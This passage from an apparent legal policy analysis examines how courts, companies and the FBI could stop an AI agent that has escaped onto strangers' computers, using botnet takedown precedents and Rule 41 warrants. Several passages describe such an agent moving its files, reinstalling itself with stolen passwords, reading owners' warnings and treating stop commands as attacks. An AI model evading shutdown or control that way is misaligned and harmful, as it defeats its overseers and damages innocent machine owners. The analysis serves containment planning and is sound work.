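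Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, but it sent so many test messages to find new ones that it clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it led to an outage of several hours in the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It also got into cash machines at two banks. Much of the damage came from the search for machines to repair, so testing the repair would not have prevented it.

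Later attempts focused on household devices. Wifatch, which Symantec described in 2015, removed other malware from routers and left messages telling owners to change their passwords. Hajime, discovered in 2016, blocked some of the routes the Mirai botnet used, but the protection disappeared when the device restarted. Neither is known to have caused as much harm as Welchia, although their creators kept the ability to control thousands of other people's devices. BrickerBot went further in 2017 and disabled insecure devices so that botnets could not use them. Customers of Sierra Tel, a small California telephone company, lost their internet connections and had to have their modems repaired or replaced.

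These programs had easier targets than an AI agent would be. Blaster had a known file name and did not change its behaviour when Welchia arrived. A program that looked for a fixed set of files to delete could miss a copy the agent had moved, or delete something the owner needed.

### Programs that hunt a rogue AI

One way to respond to an agent that adapts is to send another agent after it. Gruetzemacher discusses two 2025 proposals by Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND. A "hunter/killer" AI would seek out a rogue AI and eradicate it from the systems it had spread to, while "digital vermin" would spread quickly and use up computing resources that the rogue AI needed. Both are hypothetical, and Vermeer was unsure whether the vermin could compete with the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher thinks an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

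Under current law, a private company could not release a hunter agent or digital vermin onto strangers' machines. The appeal court in the Amazon case treated an AI agent as a tool, so a court following it would look for the person using the hunter. That person meant the hunter to enter other people's computers, so intent would be easy to prove, whereas it may be missing when an agent escapes by accident. A developer could therefore be guilty of breaking into computers to stop its agent, even if it was innocent of the agent's own break-in. Digital vermin would be even harder to defend because they work by making computers less available, which the CFAA counts as damage.

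Government approval would help only with a hunter that stayed within narrow limits. The August scheme requires written approval before each operation, but a company can't submit a complete list of targets for a hunter that chooses its next machine as it goes. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits would operate outside government supervision, which could expose the company to significant liability. The law firm Crowell says in *License to Hack* that AI tools could trigger lawsuits or the loss of the bond "at machine speed".

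A company can already run a hunter across its own network, and a group of companies could agree in writing to let one run across all of theirs. That would cover much of what a large organisation needs, though not forgotten servers or household devices. The hunter would still need a fixed list of permitted machines. Raghavan and colleagues say a defensive agent might treat a compromised machine as another system to test, and warn of liability if the agent crosses from the company's network to a third party's computers.

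## Civil court orders won by private companies

A company that wants to disrupt a botnet without hacking anyone can sue the operators, even if it doesn't know who they are, and ask a judge to order other companies to cut them off. Microsoft developed this procedure in 2010, and Google has since used it. A judge can grant the first order on the day the company files. But a lawsuit must name a defendant, and when an agent has escaped by accident, the only obvious defendant is its developer.

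### From complaint to judgment

The company files a complaint against "John Does", a placeholder for the unknown operators, and asks the court to keep the case secret for a few days. It also applies for a temporary restraining order ex parte, meaning the judge decides before hearing the other side. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires sworn facts showing that the company will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the operators can be heard. The company's lawyer must also explain why the court shouldn't require notice. This is easy to explain in botnet cases, because operators who learned of the case would move their servers. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it.

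In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found irreparable harm, meaning harm that money would not put right, in Google's case against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The judge relied on the damage to Google's reputation, its losses from advertising fraud and the cost of its investigation, and noted that the defendants would probably never pay damages.

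The company must post a bond, which the court can use to compensate a party it wrongly restrained. Google posted $75,000. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) gives a range of $50,000 to $250,000. Hogan-Burney was a manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and Ramsey litigates such cases, so they are defending their own work. Rule 65 mentions only parties to the case, so someone outside the case who loses a website as a side effect may have no claim on the bond.

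Once the operators have lost control, the company notifies them by emailing the addresses they gave when registering their domains and by publishing the court papers on a website. The judge then considers a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. The company must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The operators hardly ever appear, so most cases end in a default judgment, which can take more than a year. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), Microsoft sued over the Bamital botnet on 31 January 2013, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia made the injunction permanent on 2 April 2014.

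### The legal claims

The main claim is usually under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which requires a loss of at least $5,000. The cost of investigating a botnet easily meets that threshold. Most complaints add trespass to chattels, a common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property, such as a computer. Trademark claims under the Lanham Act cover operators who send emails in the company's name or sell fake versions of its software. In its 2020 case against the TrickBot botnet, Microsoft also claimed copyright infringement because the malware included code copied from Microsoft.

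Since 2012 Microsoft has also sued under RICO, the federal law against organised crime, which lets it treat several loosely connected people as one enterprise. In June 2026 it used RICO against the operators of Amadey, which helps criminals get into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Different criminals had written the two programs but ran them on shared servers, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026).

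### Orders to companies that did nothing wrong

An injunction normally binds the defendants, the people who work for them and anyone who knowingly acts with them. A registry, which keeps the master list of all domain names with a particular ending, is none of these. To bind a registry, judges use the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions".

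In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the All Writs Act to uphold an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court reasoned that the company was closely enough connected to the investigation, the burden on it was small, and the FBI could not have recorded the numbers without its help. A registry meets these conditions easily. But a court can use the Act only in a case it already has the power to hear, and the Act does not give judges a general power to stop dangerous software.

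The judge in the BadBox case ordered the registries to transfer the listed domains to a registrar of Google's choice, within three business days if practicable. He only requested that hosts block the botnet's traffic, suspend its services and preserve the evidence. A request may be enough, because hosts are often willing to act but want legal cover. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey report that providers in the US have uniformly insisted on a court order before acting against malicious infrastructure. Their claim seems too strong, since McColo's suppliers disconnected it without one, but it may well be true of large providers today.

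### Waledac, from filing to effect

Waledac was a spam botnet of roughly 70,000 to 90,000 computers, which found their instructions through 277 domain names. All but one ended in .com, and the .com registry, VeriSign, was in Virginia, so Microsoft sued there, although most of the holders had registered their names through Chinese companies.

Microsoft filed its complaint over the Waledac botnet on Monday 22 February 2010. Judge Leonie Brinkema held a private hearing and signed the order the same day, according to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*. The order told VeriSign to lock the domain names to prevent transfers and to remove them from the list that computers use to find websites. The domains were offline within 48 hours, according to *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015), a legal history based on the court filings. University researchers separately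 disrupted the messages that Waledac's machines passed directly to one another, which an order to a registry could not stop.

Microsoft had three days before it had to notify the defendants, according to Hiller, or four, according to *DNS Abuse*, a presentation by Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer. It then sent notices by email, fax and post, and through the Chinese justice ministry. The domain holders had until 8 March to object. One of them, Stephen Paluck, said he had handed his domain to somebody else and knew nothing about a botnet. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped him clean his computer. The botnet's operators never appeared in court, and on 27 October, eight months after Microsoft filed the case, the court gave it the domains permanently.

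The order kept Waledac's operators from regaining control. But eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* reported that Microsoft still counted 58,000 infected internet addresses in late August, down from 64,000 five weeks earlier. This mattered little while Waledac's bots were idle, but an agent with its own model would have kept working at all 58,000 addresses.

### What the later cases added

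| Case | Filed | First order | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | 22 February 2010 | Same day | Disabling domains before telling their holders |
| Rustock | 9 February 2011 | 9 March 2011 | Seizing servers |
| Nitol | 10 September 2012 | Same day | Taking over a domain service with legitimate users |
| Citadel | 29 May 2013 | Same day | Sending instructions to hijacked machines |
| ZeroAccess | 25 November 2013 | Same day | Ordering 45 internet providers to block addresses |
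| No-IP | 19 June 2014 | 26 June 2014 | Taking over domains of an American company |
| Amadey and StealC | 10 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Suing over two malware families as one conspiracy |

Courts can act fast, though the Rustock order took four weeks, at least partly because the judge asked what authority he had over companies that were not defendants. Microsoft cited the All Writs Act in response. Most of the delay comes before filing. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say it takes time to map enough of a botnet's infrastructure for a disruption to matter. An agent could move or copy itself in the meantime.

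Machines in the Rustock botnet took instructions from fixed internet addresses, so seizing domain names would not have been enough. Microsoft used a trademark provision that lets a judge order the seizure, without warning, of counterfeit goods and of equipment and records connected with them. US marshals went to the data centres with Microsoft's experts and removed the servers. By one measurement, Rustock's spam fell from 1,000 to 2,000 emails a second to one or two. The provision would rarely help against a runaway agent, because the agent may not be using anybody's trademark and its servers may belong to its victims.

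Nitol's operators used a Chinese domain service, 3322.org, that also had many legitimate customers. The court gave Microsoft control of the entire domain, and Microsoft blocked about 70,000 malicious subdomains and let the rest through. Over 16 days it blocked 609 million connections and allowed nearly 35 million valid requests, according to Hiller. It then returned the domain to its owner under a settlement. This is probably the best model for stopping an agent that hides its messages inside a popular service, though the service itself could filter the traffic better.

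The same approach failed with No-IP, an American service that gives home users a fixed name for a changing internet address. Microsoft took over 23 of its domains and again tried to let legitimate traffic through, but a technical fault cut off many ordinary customers. No-IP said millions were affected and that it would have blocked the malicious names at once if Microsoft had asked. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call it a "brief period of outage" and say Microsoft couldn't ask because No-IP seemed complicit. But when Microsoft settled the case in July 2014, it said No-IP had not been knowingly involved. The judge had issued the order without hearing from No-IP, and hearing from it first might have prevented the outage.

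Citadel is the most relevant of these cases to a runaway agent because the court let a private company change what strangers' computers did. Microsoft could redirect infected machines to its own servers and, as Boscovich (2014), in *Taking Down Botnets*, told a Senate committee, "install a curative file that stops the harmful acts of the botnet". If a machine was still infected after two weeks, Microsoft could lock its browser for 20 minutes onto a page offering clean-up tools. (The FBI had obtained an order to send a stop command in the Coreflood case two years earlier.)

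A Swiss security researcher objected that changing a computer's settings without the owner's consent is illegal in most countries. Hiller answers that Microsoft had a judge's approval. That is a good answer for machines in the US, but it does not settle the matter elsewhere. The judge also relied on Microsoft's Windows licence, presumably because it allows updates. The developer of a runaway agent has no such licence with the people whose machines the agent hijacks.

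### TrickBot and the problem of recovery

In October 2020 a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft disable the servers behind TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft reported on 20 October that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including 58 of the 59 that the operators had added after the first takedown. Seven of the original servers were harder to disable because they were hijacked household devices, which no hosting company could switch off. The operators rebuilt, and TrickBot was again among the most common malware in early 2021, which Microsoft leaves out of its case list, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

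Malware operations still often recover after these court orders. In May 2025 Microsoft obtained a restraining order in Georgia against ten unidentified people behind Lumma, a password-stealing program (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court*, 2025). Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains, but Lumma was spreading widely again within weeks.

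Some courts now appoint a monitor to oversee a case so that Microsoft can act quickly against new domains. In a case Microsoft filed in August 2016 against a Russian state hacking group, a monitor served until March 2025. A similar arrangement would be almost essential against an agent. Under the BadBox order, Google has to go back to the judge for each new batch of domains, and an agent that improvises might change its route several times before the judge reads the application.

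Critics object to the use of restraining orders as well as to the limited results. Lubin and Marinotti (2021), in *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated*, argue that these orders were never designed for global cybercrime. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that courts have always adapted injunctions to new kinds of harm, and that waiting for better international institutions would leave today's victims unprotected. They are right that injunctions are flexible, but almost all of these orders were unopposed, and Microsoft's lawyers cite earlier orders as precedents for new ones. The legal basis is therefore less secure than the number of successful cases suggests, and a host or machine owner who fought an order might win.

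### Cases involving AI services

No company appears to have used the procedure against a runaway agent, but Microsoft has used it to protect an AI service. In December 2024 it sued a group that had stolen customers' keys to OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The group sold access to the models, along with software for evading their safeguards, and buyers made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize the domains the group used. An agent that calls a model with a stolen key harms the model's host in much the same way, so the host should be able to sue in its own right, although it would still need a person as the defendant.

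A company seeking a court order can use its own failed attempts to stop the defendants as evidence. In a 2026 case, Microsoft sued a group it calls Fox Tempest, which had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts to obtain certificates that made malware look trustworthy. Microsoft had already revoked over 200 certificates without stopping the group. According to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026), the judge treated that failure as a reason to intervene and granted a preliminary injunction on 22 May. A developer could similarly show that it had revoked an agent's keys and that the agent kept returning with new ones.

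Companies can also use civil courts against criminals who rent out computing power. In January 2026 Microsoft acted against RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters, some of whom used AI to write their messages. Microsoft went to court in Florida and, because a British company hosted part of the service, in the UK as well. The UK case was its first major civil action outside the US, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*.

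### Who could sue over a runaway agent

The owner of a hijacked machine has the most straightforward claim. Hugging Face could probably have sued unknown hackers on 13 July, because the evidence it had then looked like an ordinary attack. A judge could reasonably have inferred intent from that evidence and ordered Modal, for example, to preserve the container the agents were using. But an owner may not know about the agent, and even if it does, its losses on one machine may not seem to justify orders covering hundreds of machines.

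A large software company could ask for a broader order. Microsoft and Google based their claims partly on harm to their customers and reputations across millions of devices, and either could make the same claim about an agent spreading through Windows or Android. A cloud host could sue over accounts that an agent opened with stolen money.

The developer could be a plaintiff if somebody stole the model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a court to order the seizure of stolen secrets ex parte, and model weights would probably qualify. But the person holding the secrets must have taken part in the theft, so a developer could not use this power against the innocent owner of a hijacked machine. Copyright law has a similar gap, because it is hard to say who infringed the developer's rights if the developer's own agent made the copy.

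If the agent escaped by accident, the developer has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the machines' owners have done nothing wrong. An owner can instead sue the developer, which can then agree to an injunction. Microsoft ended part of its 2011 case over the Kelihos botnet with this kind of agreement, in which a Czech company whose domain the botnet had used agreed to check its customers' identities. A developer could agree to stop serving the model, hand over its records and pay for the clean-up, and the judge could also issue orders to hosts under the All Writs Act. Federal courts dismiss collusive lawsuits, but an owner whose machine an agent has damaged has a real dispute with the developer.

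The difficulty is finding a suitable legal claim. An accidental break-in may not violate the CFAA, and without a federal claim the owner might have to rely on negligence or nuisance under state law, both of which Microsoft has pleaded in botnet cases. A federal court can hear a state-law claim if the owner and the developer come from different states and enough money is at stake, but this is harder to establish when the defendants are unnamed. If the federal court has no jurisdiction, the All Writs Act cannot supply it, and the owner would have to try a state court's powers over third parties. Pleading several claims from the start would therefore help the owner.

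### An injunction against software

An injunction cannot bind an AI agent. Rule 65 covers a defendant's "agents", but the word means people and organisations that act for the defendant. The Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as a tool in the Amazon case. Courts enforce injunctions by fining or jailing those who disobey, and they cannot do either to a program. Telling the agent about the order could be harmful if it can read its email and responds by moving to other infrastructure.

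Registries and hosts carried out the shutdowns in nearly all these cases, and they can cut off a program just as they can cut off a criminal. The BadBox judge forbade the defendants to run their botnet "anywhere in the world", but nobody was relying on them to obey. The court does need a legal person as defendant so that there is a case to decide, but the developer can fill that role.

### When there is no domain or command server

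For an agent that calls a hosted model, the model's provider takes the place of VeriSign. If the provider is also the developer, it can cut off its own agent without an order. An order is more useful when the agent has switched to another company's model with a stolen key, because that company may want legal protection before it suspends a customer or hands over records. If the agent runs on rented machines, a judge can order the host to suspend the accounts and preserve the virtual machines.

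The nearest precedent for an agent without a central server is ZeroAccess, a botnet whose operators Microsoft sued in 2013. The hijacked computers passed updates to one another but took their instructions for advertising fraud from 18 servers in Europe. A Texas court could only ask the European hosts to disconnect those servers, so it also ordered 45 American internet providers to block traffic to and from them. The operators moved to new IP addresses, but police led by Germany's federal criminal office traced these, and the operators sent out a last update containing the words "White Flag". By early 2015, however, a smaller version of the botnet was being used for fraud again.

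That order worked because ZeroAccess still depended on a few servers that its operators controlled. An agent with its own model on every machine might not need any such servers. A judge could order internet providers to block the hijacked machines, but this would cut off innocent owners, such as a clinic or a family, who had no chance to object. The agent would also keep running on the disconnected machines. A Citadel-style stop instruction would do less harm to owners, but it works only if the agent still fetches instructions, and the developer would need a better legal basis than a Windows licence.

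The judge could instead order providers to warn each owner and disconnect only those who do not respond within, say, 24 hours. This is fairer to owners and probably easier to defend on appeal, but it gives the agent another day to copy itself.

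## Government warrants to act inside infected machines

US federal authorities can get permission to change a computer without asking its owner, which private plaintiffs rarely get. They were cautious at first: in 2011 the FBI sent a command that paused a botnet's program, but removed the program only where owners had agreed in writing. In 2021 it deleted files from hundreds of email servers and told the owners afterwards. In these cases criminals or foreign intelligence services had planted the software deliberately, and it behaved predictably. A runaway agent may not have been planted deliberately, and its behavior may be harder to predict.

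### Coreflood: a stop command and a consent form

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and sent their banking passwords to criminals. It had infected more than two million computers, according to the Department of Justice, and hundreds of thousands were still infected in April 2011. On 11 April the department filed a civil complaint in Connecticut against 13 unidentified operators. The next day the FBI seized five command servers and 29 domain names under criminal warrants, and a judge issued a temporary restraining order. The order let the FBI run substitute servers to respond when infected computers connected for instructions. These servers sent Coreflood a command to stop running, whereas a sinkhole normally sends no reply.

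The complaint relied on two statutes that let the Attorney General sue to stop a crime in progress. Section 1345 of title 18 covers fraud, including fraud over the internet, and section 2521 covers felony wiretapping. Both allow a judge to take "such other action, as is warranted" to prevent continuing and substantial injury. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2017), from a later botnet case, argues that the government therefore does not have to prove irreparable harm, although a private company must. Some courts require the government to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the crime is happening, while others require it to prove that the crime is more likely than not happening.

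The FBI had to keep repeating the stop command because Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted. The command worked partly because Coreflood was old and did not check that commands came from its operators. Many newer botnets do, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out.

The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by 22 April, daily check-ins from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the US and by more than 75% abroad. Check-ins are only a rough measure of infections, because a computer may check in each time it restarts. The fall abroad happened without the stop command, which the FBI sent only to computers in the US. Seizing the servers had prevented Coreflood from updating itself, which let antivirus companies catch up, and this may explain much of the decline.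 The stop command mainly gave owners time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate without losing more data.

To reach the owners, the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and a notice to pass on. Its field offices contacted organisations they could identify from public records, including three airports, five banks and about 20 hospitals and health care companies. These organisations also received a form they could sign to let the FBI delete Coreflood. The government told the judge that it did not need court permission to delete the program if the owner had consented in writing. By June the FBI had removed Coreflood from about 19,000 computers belonging to 24 organisations.

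The consent form would be useful against a runaway agent because consent does not depend on anyone having committed a crime. The injunction statutes would be less useful, since wire fraud requires fraudulent intent and felony wiretapping requires intentional interception, and neither fits an agent that escaped by accident. Bills introduced in 2016, 2018 and 2021 would have extended section 1345 to some intrusions affecting at least 100 computers, but none passed, and those intrusion offences also require intent. Section 1345 would already apply if a gang used a stolen model to defraud people.

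A substitute server might also fail technically because an AI agent can assess whether a message is genuine, whereas Coreflood obeyed any command in the right format. The agent might treat an unexpected order to stop as an attack.

### One judge for many districts

Before December 2016, federal magistrate judges could generally issue warrants only for property in their own districts, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016). The US has 94 federal districts, and a botnet can have victims in all of them. On 28 April 2016, the Supreme Court sent Congress an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016). Congress did not block it, and it took effect on 1 December.

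The new paragraph, Rule 41(b)(6), lets a magistrate judge authorise remote searches of computers inside or outside the district, as long as activities related to the crime may have occurred there. It offers two grounds:

- Ground A applies if somebody has used technology to conceal where the computer or its data is.
- Ground B applies in an investigation of a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the computer damage offences, if the affected computers have been "damaged without authorization" and are in five or more districts.

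Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the person whose property they searched or whose information they took. They may do this electronically, and they comply even if the message never arrives.

Caldwell (2016), in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants for Certain Remote Searches*, defended the amendment as a rule about which judge may hear an application. Caldwell argued that warrants for remote searches already existed and that investigators would still have to show probable cause. Senators Ron Wyden and Rand Paul introduced a bill to stop the amendment, objecting that one judge could now authorise the government to hack vast numbers of computers, many of them belonging to victims. Caldwell was right about the text, but the amendment removed a real restraint on large operations, which was the need to make up to 94 simultaneous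 applications.

The five-district condition depends on where the computers are, not where their owners live. An agent might run on virtual machines rented by customers in thirty states but hosted in only two or three districts, because cloud companies concentrate their data centres in places such as northern Virginia. If the computers are in fewer than five districts, investigators could apply for a warrant in each one under the ordinary rule. They would need at most four warrants, which magistrates can issue by telephone, so the condition should not cause much delay.

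Ground A could apply to an agent that hides its location behind relays. It is not limited to computer damage offences, but the warrant still needs probable cause connected with some crime. Ground A would not apply to a hijacked machine whose location investigators can easily look up.

### From redirected bots to deleted files

The FBI used the new rule in April 2017 against Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam and stole passwords. Kelihos had infected between 25,000 and 100,000 computers worldwide, about 5–10% of them in the US. The infected computers exchanged lists of one another's addresses, so the FBI joined the exchange and supplied lists that pointed to its own sinkhole. A restraining order required two registries to redirect three domains that the computers would try as a backup.

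The operation left Kelihos on the victims' computers but changed the lists stored there. Peterson, an FBI investigator, wrote in *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017) that it was "unsettled" whether this counted as a search or seizure, and the government sought a warrant as a precaution. Peterson asked for 30 days instead of the usual maximum of 14, because computers that were switched off would receive the new list only when they reconnected. That November, the FBI obtained another warrant, which forbade it to capture content or block a computer's internet access (Peterson, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, 2017). It applied again in 2018.

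The 2021 operation against hackers who had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers went further. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group called Hafnium. The hackers left web shells, small scripts that let them send commands to a server through a web page. After Microsoft published its report on the attacks on 2 March, many owners cleaned their servers, but a scan on 31 March showed that hundreds of shells remained. The FBI obtained a warrant allowing it to act from 9 April. It used the shells' passwords to access them, copied each shell as evidence, and then sent a command through the shell that made the server delete it.

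| Operation | Machines affected | Action taken | Legal basis | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands of computers | Repeated stop command; removal with consent | Injunction under sections 1345 and 2521; warrants for servers and domains | Through internet providers and FBI offices | US check-ins fell nearly 90% by 22 April |
| Kelihos, 2017 | 25,000–100,000 computers worldwide | New address lists leading to a sinkhole | Same injunction statutes, plus a Rule 41(b)(6) warrant | Planned after seven days, by online publication | Computers redirected; malware stayed on them |
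| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | Copied and deleted web shells | Rule 41(b)(6) warrant | By email, with permission to delay up to 30 days | Shells gone; security flaws remained |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Command devices for thousands of infected devices | Removed malware and closed ports used for remote management | Rule 41 warrants | By email, directly or through providers | Russian military intelligence lost control; other devices stayed infected |
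| Qakbot, 2023 | Over 700,000 computers worldwide, over 200,000 in the US | Made computers download an uninstaller | Rule 41 warrants | Publicly and through partner organisations | Botnet dismantled; new Qakbot attacks by December |
| KV, announced 2024 | Hundreds of US routers | Deleted malware and blocked control traffic | Rule 41 warrants | Directly or through internet providers | Restarting a router removed the block |
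| PlugX, announced 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Sent the malware's own self-delete command | Nine Rule 41 warrants | Through internet providers | Malware deleted |
| Masquerade, 2026 | TP-Link routers in more than 23 states | Reset altered settings and blocked the way in | Court authorisation in Pennsylvania | Through internet providers | Hackers shut out; owners could reverse the changes |
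| Gootloader, 2026 | Over 100 servers | Removed malware and seized domains | Warrants | Through internet providers and response teams | Servers cleaned |

The numbers in the table measure different things. The Cyclops Blink operation cleaned only the devices that passed commands to the other infected devices. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, but the November 2026 operation removed it from just over 100 servers, including hijacked websites, according to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Cleaning those servers first makes sense if they control or infect the other computers. This shortcut would not work against an agent that carries its own model.

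Disconnecting a botnet without deleting its malware is still common. On 31 August 2026, authorities in four countries and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since at least 2003. CrowdStrike exploited the botnet's own design to cut more than 15,000 infected computers off from its operators, as Martin (2026) reported in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. A CrowdStrike researcher called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted.

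### Whether seizing includes deleting

Rule 41(b)(6) lets investigators search computers and "seize or copy" information, but it does not mention deletion. In the Exchange case, the FBI treated each web shell as evidence of the crime and a tool used to commit it, so it copied the shell and then removed the original. This reasoning works well for a file that the hackers installed, because removing it is like taking a burglar's crowbar from a victim's house.

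The seizure argument works less well for changes to a machine's settings, because closing a port takes nothing that the government could be said to have seized. The Exchange warrant, which the Department of Justice made public with its *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), barred the FBI from altering the servers' functionality beyond deleting the shells. Within a year, the FBI was closing management ports on other people's firewalls. In Operation Masquerade, it reset the settings that routers used to look up website addresses, because Russian military intelligence had redirected those lookups to its own servers, and it blocked the hackers' original way in.

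The government can reply that changing a device's settings may be a seizure, which the Supreme Court defined in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. But that definition determines when the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches and seizures apply, and does not show that Rule 41 authorises every interference. The government could also ask for an additional order under the All Writs Act, which would help if a court accepted that the settings had to change for the warrant to work.

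No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a warrant can authorize the government to act inside infected machines. The hackers do not come to court, and most owners are presumably glad to have the malware removed. Courts usually enforce search rules by excluding evidence from a trial, which does not help an owner who is not being prosecuted. If the government's action damages a machine, the owner could seek compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act, although the Act exempts many discretionary decisions by officials.

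Deleting a runaway agent's program fits the Exchange precedent fairly well. Removing the extra user accounts it created, or changing passwords it stole, is closer to altering settings. Copying the evidence first would also be harder, because a model is far larger than a web shell and copying one from every machine could take longer than investigators have. They could instead keep one full copy and, for each of the others, record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. They would still need to copy the agent's logs and instructions, which are likely to differ from machine to machine.

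### Innocent owners and late notice

The Fourth Amendment requires searches and seizures to be reasonable, but an owner's innocence doesn't by itself bar them. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a newspaper's office although they didn't suspect the newspaper of a crime. In *United States v. Ramirez* (1998), it warned that excessive or unnecessary destruction of property can make an otherwise lawful search unreasonable. A remote clean-up that needlessly damages a machine could therefore be unreasonable even if investigators have a valid warrant.

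The government's main defence is that its operations are narrow. The FBI knew the exact location of each Exchange web shell and did not need to look through anyone's email. In the Kelihos case, Peterson argued that any invasion of privacy was minimal because the sinkhole collected addresses and routing information but no content. This argument is strong if investigators already know which file to delete, but it would be weaker for an agent that moves its files, since finding them could mean searching much of the owner's disk.

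Late notice is a more persuasive objection. Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021) noted that the FBI had changed privately owned Exchange servers without warning their owners, and suggested that this might be unprecedented at such a scale. Owners who don't know about the operation can't object, check for damage or explain why a server needs special care, and they may miss a later email from the FBI if it goes to a spam folder.

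The FBI answered that early disclosure could lead the hackers to change the web shells or destroy evidence. It also believed that most owners who still had the shells after a month of public warnings were unlikely to find or remove them themselves. These are decent reasons to delay disclosure briefly, but not to keep quiet once the work is finished. The FBI announced the Exchange operation publicly on 13 April, four days after the warrant allowed it to begin. It emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to reach others.

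An agent may be able to read warnings sent to the owner's email, so investigators could telephone instead. They should also tell owners soon after removing the agent, since it may have stolen passwords that still work elsewhere. A delay closer to the seven days requested for Kelihos would be easier to defend than thirty days.

### Mistakes and unfinished repairs

A command that works on one machine may damage another with different hardware or software. Before Operation Masquerade, the government tested its commands on the affected types of router, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* (2026). Owners could also undo the changes with the router's reset button, but a company can't restore a payroll server that easily.

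Investigators have usually limited the risk of damage by doing as little as possible, which can leave machines exposed. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server Vulnerabilities* (2021), the FBI left owners to repair the Exchange flaws and look for other malware that hackers had installed through the shells. Owners also had to fix the vulnerability themselves after the Cyclops Blink operation. The KV operation's protection disappeared when a router restarted.

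The government can reasonably say that owners should decide when to install updates, since an update can interrupt important work. But an owner who failed to notice a web shell for a month may also fail to read the FBI's advice about closing the flaw. By 2026 the government was more willing to block the way in rather than leave that to owners.

An agent would make a minimal clean-up riskier. If investigators delete its program but leave a stolen password working, another copy of the agent can log in and reinstall it. An effective warrant would therefore need to cover passwords, user accounts and scheduled tasks as well as the program. Most of that work would change the owner's system, and Rule 41's authority is least certain for such changes. It would be safer to pause the agent under the warrant and get the owner's consent for everything else.

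### A damage offence without human intent

The section 1030(a)(5) offences all require human intent, so if an agent escaped by accident, there may be no offence to support a warrant under ground B.

The damage part of ground B is easier to satisfy because it concerns the condition of the computers. In the Exchange affidavit, the FBI argued that installing an unauthorised web shell impaired a server's integrity. The same reasoning would cover an agent that had secretly installed itself, even if the server still worked normally.

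Investigators could probably get a first warrant while the intrusion still looked like an ordinary attack. If a developer then said the intrusion was an accident, the FBI could not safely hide this from the judge. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a deliberate or reckless falsehood essential to obtaining a warrant can invalidate it, and lower courts generally treat important omissions the same way.

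The developer's explanation would not automatically prevent a warrant. *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018) held that probable cause does not require police to rule out an innocent explanation. Investigators could point to signs that an employee had knowingly let the agent continue or that an outsider had taken control of it. They would need evidence of this, because the mere possibility that someone is guilty is not enough.

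Renewing a warrant could be harder than getting the first one. The PlugX operation needed nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring in January 2025. In an agent case, each application would come after more investigation. If investigators confirmed that the escape was accidental, the FBI could lose its authority while copies of the agent were still running.

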